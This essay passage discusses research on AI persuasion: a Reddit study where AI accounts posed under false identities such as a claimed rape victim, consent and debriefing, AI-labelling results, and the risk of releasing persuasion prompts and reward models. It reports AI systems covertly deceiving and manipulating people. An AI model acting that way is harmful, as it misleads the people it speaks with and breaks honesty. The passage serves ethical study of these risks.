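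Linch reports that the AI accounts on a Reddit forum ranked in the 98th percentile of users for how often they changed minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The figures aren't directly comparable, because only the first counts people who said their views had changed. The Reddit result also doesn't show that AI can get people to pay attention to opposing arguments, because people on this forum ask for them.

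Linch considers the study unethical but also more realistic for that reason, since anyone using AI to manipulate people would lie too. However, the false identities make the results harder to interpret, because a reader who was persuaded by a supposed rape victim may have been responding to the claimed experience rather than the argument. The comparison with ordinary users can't separate these two effects.

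Inviting counterarguments on a forum isn't consent to an experiment. The field experiment shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion with at least partial consent. Its participants agreed to use the service and knew that it might show them persuasive information, but not which topic the chatbot would raise. If this knowledge made them wary, it may have reduced the measured effect, but they could refuse or leave. The researchers also received instant alerts about conversations that looked unsafe.

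Telling people they are talking to an AI is necessary for informed consent but doesn't protect them from its arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for policies by 9.7 points on average. Messages labelled as AI-written were 1.0 point less persuasive than those labelled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.8 to 2.9).

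Debriefing therefore has to address the arguments as well as their source. In the social media test, people who had used the one-sided chatbot were still less likely eight weeks later to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. In a useful debriefing, researchers would say which side the model had been told to take, correct anything false and supply the evidence it left out. They can't debrief everyone on a public forum, because other people read the comments and leave.

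Publishing the results also creates a risk, because a campaign could use the instructions and texts that other researchers need to check a study. The risk depends on how much work the release would save the campaign. The hidden instructions that Velez and colleagues printed are a paragraph long, and anyone could have written them. The reward model from the British experiments would save far more work, because training it took tens of thousands of conversations. Researchers could publish the design, the estimates and a sample of the texts, and share the trained model or the highest-scoring messages only with people who agree to use them to check the results or build defences.
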